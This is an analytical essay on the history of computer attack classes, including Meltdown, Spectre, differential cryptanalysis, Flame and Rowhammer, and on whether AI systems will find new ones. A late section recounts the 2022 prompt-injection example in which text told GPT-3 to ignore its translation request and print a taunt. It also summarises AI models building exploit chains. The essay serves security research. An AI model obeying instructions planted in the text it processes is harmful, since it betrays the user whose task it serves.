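The Graz team had written a change to Linux, named KAISER, to hide the kernel's layout from programs. In the autumn they noticed that programmers at Google, Amazon and Microsoft were working very hard to get it adopted, sometimes without explaining why. Amazon wanted it even though one test showed some operations taking about 400% longer. The team concluded that the companies must be hiding a much worse flaw, looked for it, and had a working Meltdown attack on 3 December.

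Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer at the German company Cyberus Technology, spent an evening in late November puzzling over Fogh's post with friends. He tried the idea when he got home and had it working at two in the morning. His first reaction was "It can't be true". Kocher had left his full-time job and was studying the trade-offs between performance and security in processors when he helped find Spectre. On 13 December Intel told the Graz and Cyberus teams that Horn and others had found the flaw before them. The companies had planned a joint announcement for January, but a news site reported the Intel flaw early, so they announced the flaws on 3 January 2018.

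#### Why the chipmakers missed it

Kocher's explanation is that "the processor people were looking at performance and not looking at security". Jacob, Casey and Melaragno (2025), in *Cybersecurity Architecture*, argue more broadly that hardware and security specialists know too little about each other's fields. They think Meltdown was possible because designers, for convenience, let ordinary programs refer to the kernel's addresses and relied on a single check to block access, and that it is a mistake to blame the guessing.

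The evidence partly supports them. KAISER removes most of the kernel from the addresses an ordinary program can refer to, and this largely stops Meltdown, although it was designed for another purpose. It does not stop Spectre, which can work on addresses the victim program is allowed to use. Jacob and colleagues propose a separate remedy for Spectre, in which the hardware would distinguish between parts of the same program. Both attacks still needed the work discarded by the processor to leave a trace, which was considered harmless in earlier descriptions of the processor.

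Finding more attacks like Spectre and Meltdown was much easier once people knew where to look. *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (Schneier on Security, November 2018) reported that researchers had discovered seven more while systematically classifying the known ones.

### Ciphers

A cipher differs from hardware because its designers can publish a complete description of it. IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977 and published the whole algorithm. The weakness that later worried cryptographers followed from the published rules, not from something the description omitted, such as radio emissions or a cache.

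DES passes a message through 16 rounds of scrambling and mixes in part of the key at each one. Anyone trying to follow a message through without the key soon loses track. Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages instead. DES mixes in the key using an operation written ⊕, which compares two binary digits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If *a* and *b* are matching parts of the two messages and *k* is the part of the key mixed into both, then

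(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

and the key has dropped out. The rest of each round turns some differences into others more often than chance would, and with enough pairs of messages these small biases reveal the key. The assumption that fails is that a cipher which scrambles every message thoroughly also hides how two messages are related.

Cryptographers worked out differential cryptanalysis in public between 1988 and the early 1990s. Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a Japanese cipher, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on it that year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked, and in 1990 Sean Murphy published the method against a newer version of FEAL. Biham and Shamir soon published their own papers applying it to DES.

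Don Coppersmith, who had been on the IBM team that designed DES, then revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis "as early as 1974". The team called it the "T attack" and chose the cipher's scrambling tables to resist it. IBM kept its reasons secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have disclosed the technique and taken away an advantage the United States had over other countries. Coppersmith does not say when the NSA first learned of the technique, but those discussions imply that the agency knew by then.

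Outsiders had noticed that IBM would not explain the tables, and many suspected a hidden weakness. Coppersmith says IBM was hiding a strength, and Biham and Shamir's estimate supports him. They calculated that their attack on full DES would need about 2<sup>47.2</sup> messages, or 160 trillion, which is fewer than the 2<sup>56</sup> possible keys. Coppersmith objected to comparing the two figures, since an attacker can try keys on their own machine but has to get the victim's machine to encrypt all those messages. He considered the attack infeasible in practice. Other ciphers, whose designers had never heard of the technique, were less resistant to it.

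The Flame malware is a later case of secret cryptography, but it broke a less novel assumption. Researchers identified Flame in May 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East. It could spread by posing as a Microsoft update, which required a forged certificate, the digital document that vouches for a signature. A computer normally signs a file by using a hash function to produce a short fingerprint of it, then signing the fingerprint. This is safe only if nobody can create a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint.

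Public research had already shown that assumption to be false for MD5, an old hash function. Chinese researchers demonstrated collisions in 2004, and by 2008 an international team had used a more flexible kind of collision to forge a certificate. One of Microsoft's services was still signing certificates with MD5. When the Dutch cryptanalyst Marc Stevens, a member of the 2008 team, examined Flame's certificate, he found traces of the same general kind of collision attack as in 2008, but in an unpublished variant. Flame therefore used a new technique within a known class, which suggests that its makers employed cryptanalysts capable of original research.

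### Measurement and reasoning

These discoveries differ in how much anybody needed to measure.

| Discovery | Source of the decisive fact | What the finders used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPEST | An accident in a laboratory | Recording equipment across a street |
| Timing attacks | Published algorithms | An ordinary PC |
| Power analysis | Measurements of working chips | Inexpensive measuring equipment |
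| Rowhammer | Tests of memory chips | A laboratory rig, then ordinary computers |
| Spectre and Meltdown | Manuals and earlier research | Ordinary computers |
| Differential cryptanalysis | The cipher's specification | Calculation |
| Flame's collision | Probably the hash function's specification | Heavy computation |

Differential cryptanalysis is the clearest case of discovery by reasoning. A patient person could find it from the cipher's specification, without using a machine that runs the cipher. Horn's discovery is the best example in hardware, but documents alone could not have shown that the attack worked. Fogh had much the same idea, and when his experiment failed, other researchers took this as a sign that the attack didn't work. Manuals are also incomplete, so Kocher and colleagues had to find out by experiment how Intel's processors store some of their predictions, and their result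 differed from an earlier group's.

Rowhammer shows that the measurement and the security insight can come from different people. Nobody could have deduced from a memory chip's specification that reading one row would corrupt another, since the specification implied the opposite. But the effect had been published by 2014, and Seaborn and Dullien started from that result. Van Eck also started from a known effect: it was common knowledge that electronic equipment interferes with television sets.

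This matters for the second premise, that AI can make the conceptual step. An AI that could only read might have made that step for differential cryptanalysis, and possibly for Spectre. With an ordinary computer for experiments, it could also have confirmed Spectre and the timing attacks, and turned Rowhammer into an exploit once Kim and colleagues had published. It could not have seen the spike on Bell's oscilloscope or predicted which memory modules would fail.

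## What the record shows about delay, secrecy and independent discovery

Eleven attack classes can be dated, at least roughly. In the table, "effect" means the behaviour the attack later used, such as a program crashing on overlong input. A demonstration is a working attack or, for a cipher, a method worked out on paper.

| Attack class | Effect first on record | Attack first demonstrated | Attack first public | Known effect to attack (years) | Secret to public (years) |
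|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 1972 | 1988 | 1988 | 16 | – |
| Format string | 1989 | 1999 | 1999 | 10 | – |
| SQL injection | 1998 | 1998 | 1998 | 0 | – |
| Code reuse | 1997 | 1997 | 1997 | 0 | – |
| Request smuggling | 2005 | 2005 | 2005 | 0 | – |
| Rowhammer | 2012 | 2015 | 2015 | 3 | – |
| Spectre and Meltdown | 1995 | 2017 | 2018 | 22 | – |
| Timing attacks | Before 1995 | 1995 | 1995 | Unknown | – |
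| Radiated signals | 1943, in secret | 1943, in secret | 1985 | – | 42 |
| Power analysis | By 1955, in secret | 1999 | 1999 | – | 44 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974, in secret | 1974, in secret | 1990 | – | 16 |

Several of these dates are judgement calls. For Rowhammer, 2012 is the year Intel applied for its patents, and for Spectre and Meltdown, 1995 is the year of the warning about Intel's processors. Specialists knew before 1995 that timing could leak a little information, but it is unclear how long before.

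### From a known effect to an attack

Seven classes have a dated effect that was not a government or company secret. Their gaps are 0, 0, 0, 3, 10, 16 and 22 years, with a median of 3 years.

That median is Rowhammer's gap, so it depends on the date from which Rowhammer is counted. Memory makers had seen cells disturb each other since Intel's first DRAM chip in 1970. Counting from then makes Rowhammer's gap 45 years and the median 10 years. Counting from the first scientific account in 2014 makes both one year. The spread is more informative, since three classes went from effect to attack within a year and three took a decade or more.

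In the quick cases, the people who noticed the effect were already thinking about attacks. The slow cases are harder to explain. Miller's team found the csh bug while studying reliability, so it is understandable that nobody on the team turned the bug into an attack. But the 1972 Air Force panel was studying security, and it described both the effect and the attack.

In Shostack + Friends' *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008), Adam Shostack blamed secrecy for the slow arrival of defences against buffer overflows. He argued that if Aleph One's tutorial had come out in 1985, most of the defences would have been in place when the internet came along. A reader called Pete replied that overflows were less a secret than a weakness nobody had bothered to develop. The documents fit Pete's account better, since the panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), was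 marked "Approved for public release", and specialists wrote openly about overflows after the Morris worm. Another commenter thought the tutorial mattered because it showed how easy the attack was, which changed people's minds about how serious such bugs were.

The dates are uncertain. One commenter in the same discussion remembered students using the same kind of flaw in Fortran programs to run whatever instructions they liked in about 1976 to 1978. If that memory is right, the overflow gap shrinks from 16 years to about 5, though the median stays at 3.

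Hackaday suggested that Spectre and Meltdown were so hard to exploit that it took twenty years. That is probably true of the early years, because researchers had no working cache attacks until about 2005. Difficulty explains less of the delay near the end, when Prescher got Meltdown working in a single night.

### From secret knowledge to publication

The other three classes began as secrets. Their gaps are 16, 42 and 44 years, with a median of 42. The 44-year figure, for power analysis, is the weakest, because American codemakers knew by 1955 only that power lines leaked, and Kocher's statistical method came much later. Without that figure, the median is 29 years.

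Unlike the delays above, these arose because a few people already understood the problem and everybody else had to catch up. Outsiders ended all three secrets by working out the attacks themselves, although van Eck knew that defence specialists had long been aware of the danger. Coppersmith explained IBM's part in differential cryptanalysis only after academics had published the technique. The delays therefore measure how far public research lagged behind a few organisations with good reasons to look.

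Researchers who intend to publish keep secrets for much less time. The public learned of Spectre and Meltdown seven months after Horn told the chipmakers. A secret is also hard to keep when many companies must act on it. According to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, in 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a major flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns website names into network addresses. Sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters to plan a response, and several companies released patches together on 8 July, but the details leaked onto a blog 13 days later.

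Keeping an attack secret does not stop others from finding it. An anonymous commenter on Shostack + Friends gave the example of Steve Bellovin, who withheld an attack on DNS for fear of making things worse, but attackers learned of it anyway. The same commenter recalled, less certainly, that Vern Paxson had kept quiet about a way to flood a target by bouncing traffic off other machines because he knew of no defence. Years later, another researcher rediscovered the problem and proposed a defence.

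### How often people find the same flaw

Researchers have measured rediscovery only for individual vulnerabilities. In the best-known study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (RAND Corporation, 2017), Ablon and Bogart used data covering 2002 to 2016 on 207 zero-day exploits, which they obtained from a private group they call BUSBY.

The analysis counted an exploit's life as over when somebody else found and disclosed a vulnerability it relied on. The 127 exploits with suitable dates had an estimated average life of 6.9 years and a median of 5.07 years. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. None of the characteristics tested, such as the type of flaw or the operating system, clearly predicted a long or short life, though the sample may have been too small to reveal a link.

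The chance of rediscovery depends heavily on the length of time measured. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.8% of the exploits BUSBY still held. Over 90 days the figure was 0.87%, and over the whole 14 years it was about 40%. Ablon and Bogart point out that people who argue about whether rediscovery is common seldom say what period they mean.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found higher rediscovery rates among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in *Taking Stock*. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties reported it. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. They lowered their first estimate for Chrome after learning that some apparent duplicates came from Google's automatic testing or from one person reporting twice. An earlier study of Microsoft's bulletins from 2002 to 2004 had found a rate of just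 under 8%.

The two studies compare different groups. Herr and colleagues looked at people reporting flaws in the same products to the same companies, while Ablon and Bogart compared a private stockpile with flaws that became public. Private groups may look for different flaws or use different methods. The repair process also affects the rediscovery rate. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Firefox and Chrome's open-source base, notes that slow patching gives people more time to rediscover a flaw. It also suggests that developers tend to fix the easy flaws before release, which leaves harder ones for others to find.

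Neither study measures how much two secret stockpiles overlap, which is what a government would most want to know when deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. Herr and colleagues note that somebody else had already found one of five serious vulnerabilities in a leak of NSA tools, but they warn against reading much into that 20%. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the RAND data small and potentially idiosyncratic.

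Rediscovery also depends on which model is searching. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three AI models three attempts at finding each of six known bugs. GPT-5.5 found the right bug in 5 of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. Newer models have since replaced all three.

These rates all measure rediscovery of individual vulnerabilities, so they provide little evidence about how often people rediscover attack classes. Someone looking for a vulnerability of a known class already knows what kind of mistake to look for and how to exploit it. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit, while for some of the classes, decades passed between the discovery of an effect and its use in an attack. A low rediscovery rate may also mean only that there are so many flaws that two people rarely find the same one. There are far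 fewer classes, so people looking for a new one might find the same one more often, but far fewer people are looking.

### Several discoverers at once

Some attack classes had several discoverers within a short time. Flashpoint, a security company, lists three independent discoverers of Meltdown and two of Spectre, and says this happens more often than many people realise. In 1997, Peslyak, Newsham and people on a Linux mailing list discussed code reuse within months of the defence that prompted it. Several academic cryptographers found parts of differential cryptanalysis between 1988 and 1990.

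Fogh thinks the flaw behind Meltdown was "ripe" for discovery. Processor researchers publish their results and start from the same papers, so the next unexplored area looks much the same to all of them. He and Daniel Gruss had already worked separately on the same leak in memory chips, and then on the same way of locating the kernel in memory.

On two other occasions Fogh had a hint. Gruss announced on Twitter that he could cause Rowhammer errors from a web page, and Fogh worked out how the evening before Gruss published the method. Another time Gruss teased him about a new cache attack, and Fogh guessed the technique. Ablon and Bogart similarly report that a hint that a particular piece of code contains a bug can be enough for exploit developers to find it.

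Hints also partly explain why several researchers found Meltdown at around the same time. The Graz team had guessed that large companies were hiding something, and Prescher started from Fogh's blog post. Horn had neither clue and reported the flaws before Fogh published his post. Fogh had also come close to finding Meltdown on his own. Horn and Fogh had both read the research of the previous few years, which is reasonable evidence that this background made the flaw easier to find.

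The relevant facts about format strings were public in 1989, but nobody is known to have combined them in the next ten years, so background knowledge alone was not enough. With Meltdown, there was also a group of researchers publishing on the same small area and reading each other's work. The record bears on the second premise, that AI can make the conceptual step, because in several cases the missing step was to connect facts that anyone could have read.

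### What is missing from the record

The cases are not a random sample. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) had the same difficulty in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*. They used only relatively old flaws that were already public, partly to avoid helping attackers, and did not claim that these were representative.

Researchers rarely publish failed searches. Fogh did publish his negative result on Meltdown, and the flaw turned out to be real. He calls it a single blind spot in the published research, but he could see that only afterwards, and he thinks most people had not believed there was a bug there. Nobody has counted the equally promising blind spots that contained no flaw. Historians also look for the early warnings only after an attack has become famous. As a result, new attack classes look easier to predict than they were.

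The table also omits discoveries that are still secret. The three secrets it includes were all eventually revealed, so the 42-year median may be too short. Ablon and Bogart faced a similar problem with exploits, but they could correct for it statistically because their data included many that were still secret when the data ended. Nobody has published such data on attack classes.

Even BUSBY's vulnerabilities often disappeared without anybody recognising them. Software makers removed the flaws behind 21 of the 207 exploits by rewriting code, apparently without knowing the flaws were there. In six other cases, somebody described the bug in public but no security advisory followed, much as happened with the csh bug.

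The record is also skewed toward dramatic cases. Writers are more likely to retell a twenty-year delay or three independent discoveries of the same class than a class that one person found and promptly published, so the medians are poor guides to the next discovery. The individual cases are better evidence of what is possible. A class can go unnoticed for a decade after the relevant facts are public, insiders can keep one secret for at least 16 years, and several groups can find one within a year.

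New classes do appear to be uncommon, as CSET says. CSET gives no count, but the eleven classes in the table became public between 1985 and 2018, or about one every three years. The list is incomplete, so the true rate is higher. For comparison, Herr and colleagues gathered more than 2,600 individual vulnerabilities for a single study. CSET also notes that researchers frequently concentrate on variants of known types, so new classes may be rare partly because few people look for them.

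## Whether undiscovered attack classes remain

If researchers publish only about one new attack class every three years, there may be few left to find, or few people may be looking. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook and Yahoo, described both possibilities in April 2026 in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In his optimistic scenario, AI is one step past human ability and there is "a huge but finite pool of flaws" to find and fix. In his pessimistic scenario, every new model will bring classes of flaws that nobody had imagined. He found it hard to predict which scenario will happen "because we are trying to model superhuman thinking".

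Whether undiscovered attack classes exist is an easier part of the question, because it depends on how people build and check computers, and there is plenty of evidence about both.

### The case that few remain

Anthropic's security researchers leaned towards the optimistic view that same month, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that Anthropic held it back from general release. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote, "There are only so many classes of vulnerabilities", and described today's attacks as "of the same shape as the attacks of 2006". They were explaining why language models had become so effective at this work, and did not try to show that the list of classes was complete. The model's reliance on well-understood techniques gave them little comfort,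 because most human attackers rely on them too.

The dates in the previous section fit their description fairly well. Nine of the eleven classes were public by 2005. The most recent one in ordinary software, request smuggling, dates from that year, and the two later ones, Rowhammer and Spectre with Meltdown, come from hardware. The list is incomplete, but we would expect a long gap like this if people had already found nearly all the classes in ordinary software, the part of computing they examine most closely.

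In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported fixing 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. It said an elite human researcher could have found any of them. Mozilla rejected the prediction that AI will find entirely new forms of vulnerability, because engineers build a browser out of modules so that people can work out whether it is correct, and this keeps it from becoming arbitrarily complex. It concluded that "defects are finite" and that defenders can now hope to find them all.

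One can make this argument stronger than Mozilla did. Each module relies on the others to meet a limited number of conditions, for example that a piece of text has the length given in its label. An attack has to break one of those conditions. Programmers use the same few designs everywhere, so there are not many kinds of condition. Skilled attackers have been testing those designs for decades, so if another kind of failure were possible, somebody would probably have found it by now.

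I find this persuasive for flaws inside a mature program, but it has several gaps.

A finite number of flaws can still include kinds that nobody has described. People found every known attack class, so a bug that an elite researcher could have found may still belong to a new class. Request smuggling arose from the interaction between two machines that each looked acceptable alone, and Spectre worked against browsers whose programmers had made no mistakes.

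The way people search also affects what they find. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a checking tool can confirm them almost perfectly. They also found many logic bugs, which they define as gaps between what code does and what its specification or security model requires. If the security model is wrong, code can match it exactly and still be open to attack.

### Programming a machine that nobody designed

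Anyone who judges a system secure is reasoning about a simplified model of it. Thomas Dullien's 2017 paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* describes precisely what can happen when a real computer departs from that model. Dullien had helped build the first Rowhammer exploits two years earlier.

On Dullien's account, a programmer starts with an intended machine, which has a set of states and rules for moving between them. The programmer then writes software that makes a general-purpose computer imitate it. But the computer can be in far more states than the intended machine. Some of them correspond to an intended state, and others occur briefly on the way from one intended state to the next. He calls the rest "weird states".

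A programming mistake or a hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state. The software keeps running and applies its normal steps to data they were not written to handle. An attacker can choose which steps run by choosing what input to send, so the inputs work like the instructions of a programming language. Dullien calls the resulting accidental computer a weird machine. An exploit is a program that runs on the weird machine and breaks one of the intended machine's security rules.

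He illustrated this with a toy server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with its own password. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so an attacker who sends the server *n* messages should obtain a particular secret with a probability of no more than

*n* / 2<sup>32</sup>

which is the chance of guessing the password. Dullien wrote two versions of the server and imagined an attacker who could flip a single bit of its memory at any moment, apart from a few protected cells. One version used linked lists, in which each entry records the location of the next, and there a single flipped bit was enough to steal the secret. The other used a simple table. Dullien proved that flipping a bit in that version helped the attacker no more than sending up to 10,000 extra messages would, which is very little against more than four billion possible passwords.

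The second result shows that people can prove some software safe even against a powerful attacker. Dullien thought such cases were exceptional, because it is very hard to work out what a weird machine can do. Specialists had repeatedly and wrongly dismissed memory errors as harmless.

This theory is weaker evidence for undiscovered classes than it may seem. Infinitely many programs can probably exploit one flaw, but most of them would be new techniques within a known class. A new class is more likely to involve a new way of reaching weird states, as Rowhammer did, or something missing from the intended machine. For example, Dullien's toy server has no clock, so his proof does not cover an attacker who measures how long the server takes to reply.

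### Why no procedure can check every program

CSET points to a more general obstacle from the theory of computation. Suppose a procedure could correctly determine, for any program, whether it would ever do something forbidden, such as printing a stored password. For any program Q, one could write a new program that runs Q in isolation, so that Q cannot print anything, and then prints the password if Q finishes. The new program prints the password if and only if Q finishes, so the procedure could determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

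The limit also applies to attackers, including AI systems. An attacker who kept trying inputs would eventually trigger a forbidden action if one were possible, but would have no general way of knowing when to give up. The limit hinders attackers less than defenders, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender wants to know that there are none.

The theorem strictly applies only to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle they could all be checked. But even Dullien's toy computer, with 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each, has 2<sup>2,097,152</sup> possible memory states, a number with more than 630,000 digits. The theorem also does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe, as Dullien did.

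The theorem also does not show that undiscovered attack classes exist, because the flaw that a checker misses could be an ordinary buffer overflow. It is about rules that somebody has stated, whereas several historical attack classes broke assumptions that nobody had written down.

### What the proofs about seL4 cover

A kernel controls everything else on a computer, so a flaw in it can defeat the barriers between programs. Klein et al. (2009) reported a computer-checked proof that the C code of one kernel, seL4, matched its specification. As the seL4 project points out, this rules out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows.

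The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. Later work removed that assumption on some processors by proving that the compiled binary code was also correct, and showed that the specification enforces the intended security rules. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where the team worked, presented a proof that information can flow through the kernel only along permitted paths. The proof covered 8,830 lines of C code on single-core computers and excluded timing.

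The project publishes its remaining assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Subject | What the proofs assume |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 hand-written lines, in the version for Arm processors, are correct |
| Hardware | It works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Hardware management | The kernel handles caches and address translation correctly, without side effects on its own behaviour |
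| Boot code | About 1,200 lines start the kernel in the right state |
| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition that keeps the kernel's own use of memory predictable |
| Direct memory access | No other device overwrites the kernel's memory |
| Side channels | The hardware model includes every relevant way for information to leak |

The last assumption matters only for the proof that secrets stay secret, and the developers write, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers places inside the kernel where one program could leave information for another, but not what a program can learn from how long operations take, which Spectre relies on.

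Faulty memory falls outside the proofs for a different reason. The developers give the example of a cosmic ray that changes a stored value, after which the kernel may no longer behave as proved. Rowhammer lets a program cause such a change on purpose. Klein and his co-authors listed correct hardware among their assumptions in 2009, five years before Kim and colleagues published their Rowhammer experiments. A team can therefore be right to list an assumption without knowing that somebody will find a way to break it.

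Researchers are now trying to extend the proof to cover timing. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that before the processor switches from one program to another, the kernel must handle every piece of hidden hardware state that could affect speed. It can divide that state between the programs, or reset it and then wait until a fixed time so that the reset itself reveals nothing. Sison's research group had earlier tested an x86 processor and two Arm processors and found that they could not reset much of this state, so some timing leaks could not be closed. An experimental processor that the group worked on with ETH Zürich has the necessary features, but the proofs are still in progress.

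Those proofs will depend on a more detailed statement of what the hardware must do, which Sison calls a new hardware–software contract. If the work succeeds, the proofs will cover a known class of leak, but not anything missing from the contract. Sison also notes that programmers reading the seL4 manual would expect some behaviour that nobody has quite proved yet, for instance when one program waits for a signal from another.

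Both sides can fairly cite seL4 as evidence. Its developers have permanently ruled out some attack classes, provided their assumptions hold, and people now have to trust a short list of assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code. But several of those assumptions are very broad. The one about side channels covers timing and any leak that nobody has thought of.

### New technology and new classes

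Mozilla's claim is about existing software. Prompt injection, which hides commands in text that a language model reads, depends on a technology that hardly anyone used before 2020.

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples using GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. He asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore that request and produce a taunt, which the model followed. Willison (2022) named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits, but had "no idea how to reliably beat" this one.

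Specialists still disagree about how new prompt injection is. *CWE-1427*, MITRE's catalogue entry for the underlying weakness, appeared in November 2024 and classifies it as a kind of command injection, a much older category. The entry also recommends an old remedy, removing dangerous characters from user input, and rates it as highly effective. This seems to conflict with David C's warning against filtering out known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. He seems to be right, since the commands are in ordinary language and need no special characters. CIRCL (2026), which runs a public vulnerability database in Luxembourg, was still listing new cases that autumn.

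New technologies can create new classes of attack. Before people built programs that take instructions in ordinary language, they had no reason to assume that such a program could tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's, so attackers had no such assumption to exploit. Something similar happened when companies connected websites to databases, and when manufacturers packed memory cells closely enough to disturb each other. New defences can also lead to new classes of attack, as code-reuse attacks showed.

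People therefore keep adding to the supply of undiscovered attack classes. Mozilla acknowledges one version of this problem in a footnote warning that code written with AI could grow beyond what humans can understand. That would undermine the main reason its engineers gave for expecting no surprises. The first premise, that undiscovered classes remain, is very likely true of computing as a whole but much less certain for a mature program whose design has stopped changing.

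### What would show that the supply is running out

A few years without a new attack class would not be enough to show that none remain. If new classes become public at random, at an average rate of one every three years, the chance of seeing none for *t* years is e<sup>−*t*/3</sup>, which is about 26% for four years and 5% for nine. So it would be unremarkable if nobody had published a new class since prompt injection in 2022. Nine years without one would be better evidence, provided that people had kept looking and computers had kept changing, but it would still be open to doubt, given how long format string attacks went unrecognised.

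Comparing different organisations' secret collections of attacks could provide another test. If the organisations had searched separately and found the same classes, there would probably be few left to find. Flame and FORCEDENTRY, two of the most sophisticated attacks that researchers have analysed, both used known classes, which mildly supports the view that few remain. But attackers tend to use the easiest method that works, so the attacks they get caught using may not be their most original.

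The most useful evidence would come from a long search in which capable people and AI systems did not favour familiar flaws. They would have to count any breach of a security rule as a success, whatever its cause, examine hardware as well as code, and publish their unsuccessful attempts. If they kept finding thousands of new instances of known classes but no new classes, including in recently introduced technology, the optimistic view would be much easier to believe.

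## What AI systems have found so far

In 2026, AI systems found thousands of new instances of known attack classes. None of the finds researchers have publicly described is clearly a new class. But researchers usually looked for familiar flaws that are easy to confirm, rather than running the open-ended searches that would best test whether undiscovered classes remain.

| Published in 2026 | Find | Known class or method | Degree of novelty |
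|---|---|---|---|
| April | Crash flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system | Integer overflow | New instance |
| April | Takeover flaw in FreeBSD, a related system | Buffer overflow and code reuse | New instance |
| April | Attacks on Linux and web browsers | Chains of up to four vulnerabilities | New combinations |
| May | Unusually reliable exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine | A flaw that was already public | Possibly a new technique |
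| June | Denial-of-service attack on web servers | Two methods about ten years old | New combination |
| July | Takeover flaw in WordPress, software for running websites | SQL injection | New instance |
| October | Two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites | Unclear from press reports | Probably new instances |
| November | Several flaws in Java, another programming language | Unclear from press reports | Probably new instances |

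### New instances

Carlini and colleagues put each copy of Claude Mythos Preview in a sealed-off environment with a program and its source code, and gave it a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check.

Its oldest find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash machines over a network and involved an integer overflow, a classic error that FORCEDENTRY also exploited. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

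A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD was even more traditional. It was a buffer overflow, like the one the Morris worm exploited in 1988. The model exploited the FreeBSD flaw with return-oriented programming and had no human help after the first request. Carlini and colleagues think such flaws survive partly because people skip files, assuming that "obviously someone would have checked that before".

OpenAI's models had a similar record. In June, The Hacker News (2026) published a list of their findings that includes a 23-year-old memory error in OpenBSD, 34 vulnerabilities in FreeBSD and ten exploitable flaws in Apple's Safari browser.

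Carlini and colleagues prefer to test models on zero-days rather than older flaws because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. When they asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published instructions. Their argument does not extend to classes of flaw, such as buffer overflows, because public training text almost certainly includes many explanations of them.

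Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that the security firm Searchlight Cyber looked for flaws in WordPress by adapting a prompt that OpenAI had published for solving a mathematical problem. The prompt told the model to start from fundamental principles and work for at least six hours. In just over ten hours, for about $25, the model found an SQL injection flaw and used it to gain full control of the server. Even with those instructions, the flaw it found belongs to a class that Forristal had described in 1998.

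### New combinations

Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen working attacks on Linux by chaining two, three or four vulnerabilities, each of which overcame a different defence. These attacks started from an ordinary user account. The model also found flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but it could not exploit any of them after several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to Linux's layers of defence.

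*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Linux by an agent using Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model than Mythos Preview. The agent spent two days trying and failing to get past one of the system's safety checks. It finished the exploit after a human expert saw how an unrelated part of Linux could help. The paper concludes that complex attacks on a hardened Linux system still need human expertise at critical steps. The results for Mythos Preview suggest that this conclusion was already out of date for the strongest models.

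The most interesting combination is an attack on HTTP/2, a set of rules that browsers and web servers use to communicate. In *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb*, the security company Calif describes how it found the attack with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which combined two methods that had each been public for about ten years. The attack could make a vulnerable server inaccessible within seconds, and it worked against the default settings of five major server programs. As far as Calif could tell, no person had combined the two methods against these servers before.

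This find also disproved an assumption behind the standard, whose designers had considered the danger that an attacker would use up a server's memory but thought the limits they set would prevent it. Five separate implementations that followed the standard were all vulnerable, so Calif concluded that "the defect is in the spec". The attack also got past a limit that servers had since adopted to block an older version of one of the methods.

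The attack seems best described as a new combination, with some new technique in one of its parts. Calif itself wrote that "None of this is completely new". The attack could arguably be called a new class, because an existing remedy had failed, but a closely related remedy worked. Servers needed to limit the number of items in a request as well as their total size. Apache's developer fixed his program on the day Calif told him about the problem.

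An expert could still easily miss this attack. Calif's account was written by someone who had helped discover an earlier attack on web compression in 2012 and had then reviewed the replacement that became part of HTTP/2. The reviewer's old notes show no sign of the new attack, because the review had concentrated on preventing the previous one. How much of the discovery was Codex's own work is less clear. Calif credits Codex with combining the two methods, but also credits a Calif researcher, Quang Luong, with discovering the exploit.

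### PHP and Java

The two most alarming discoveries of the autumn are the hardest to classify, because press reports describe what an attacker could do but not the mistake that made the attack possible.

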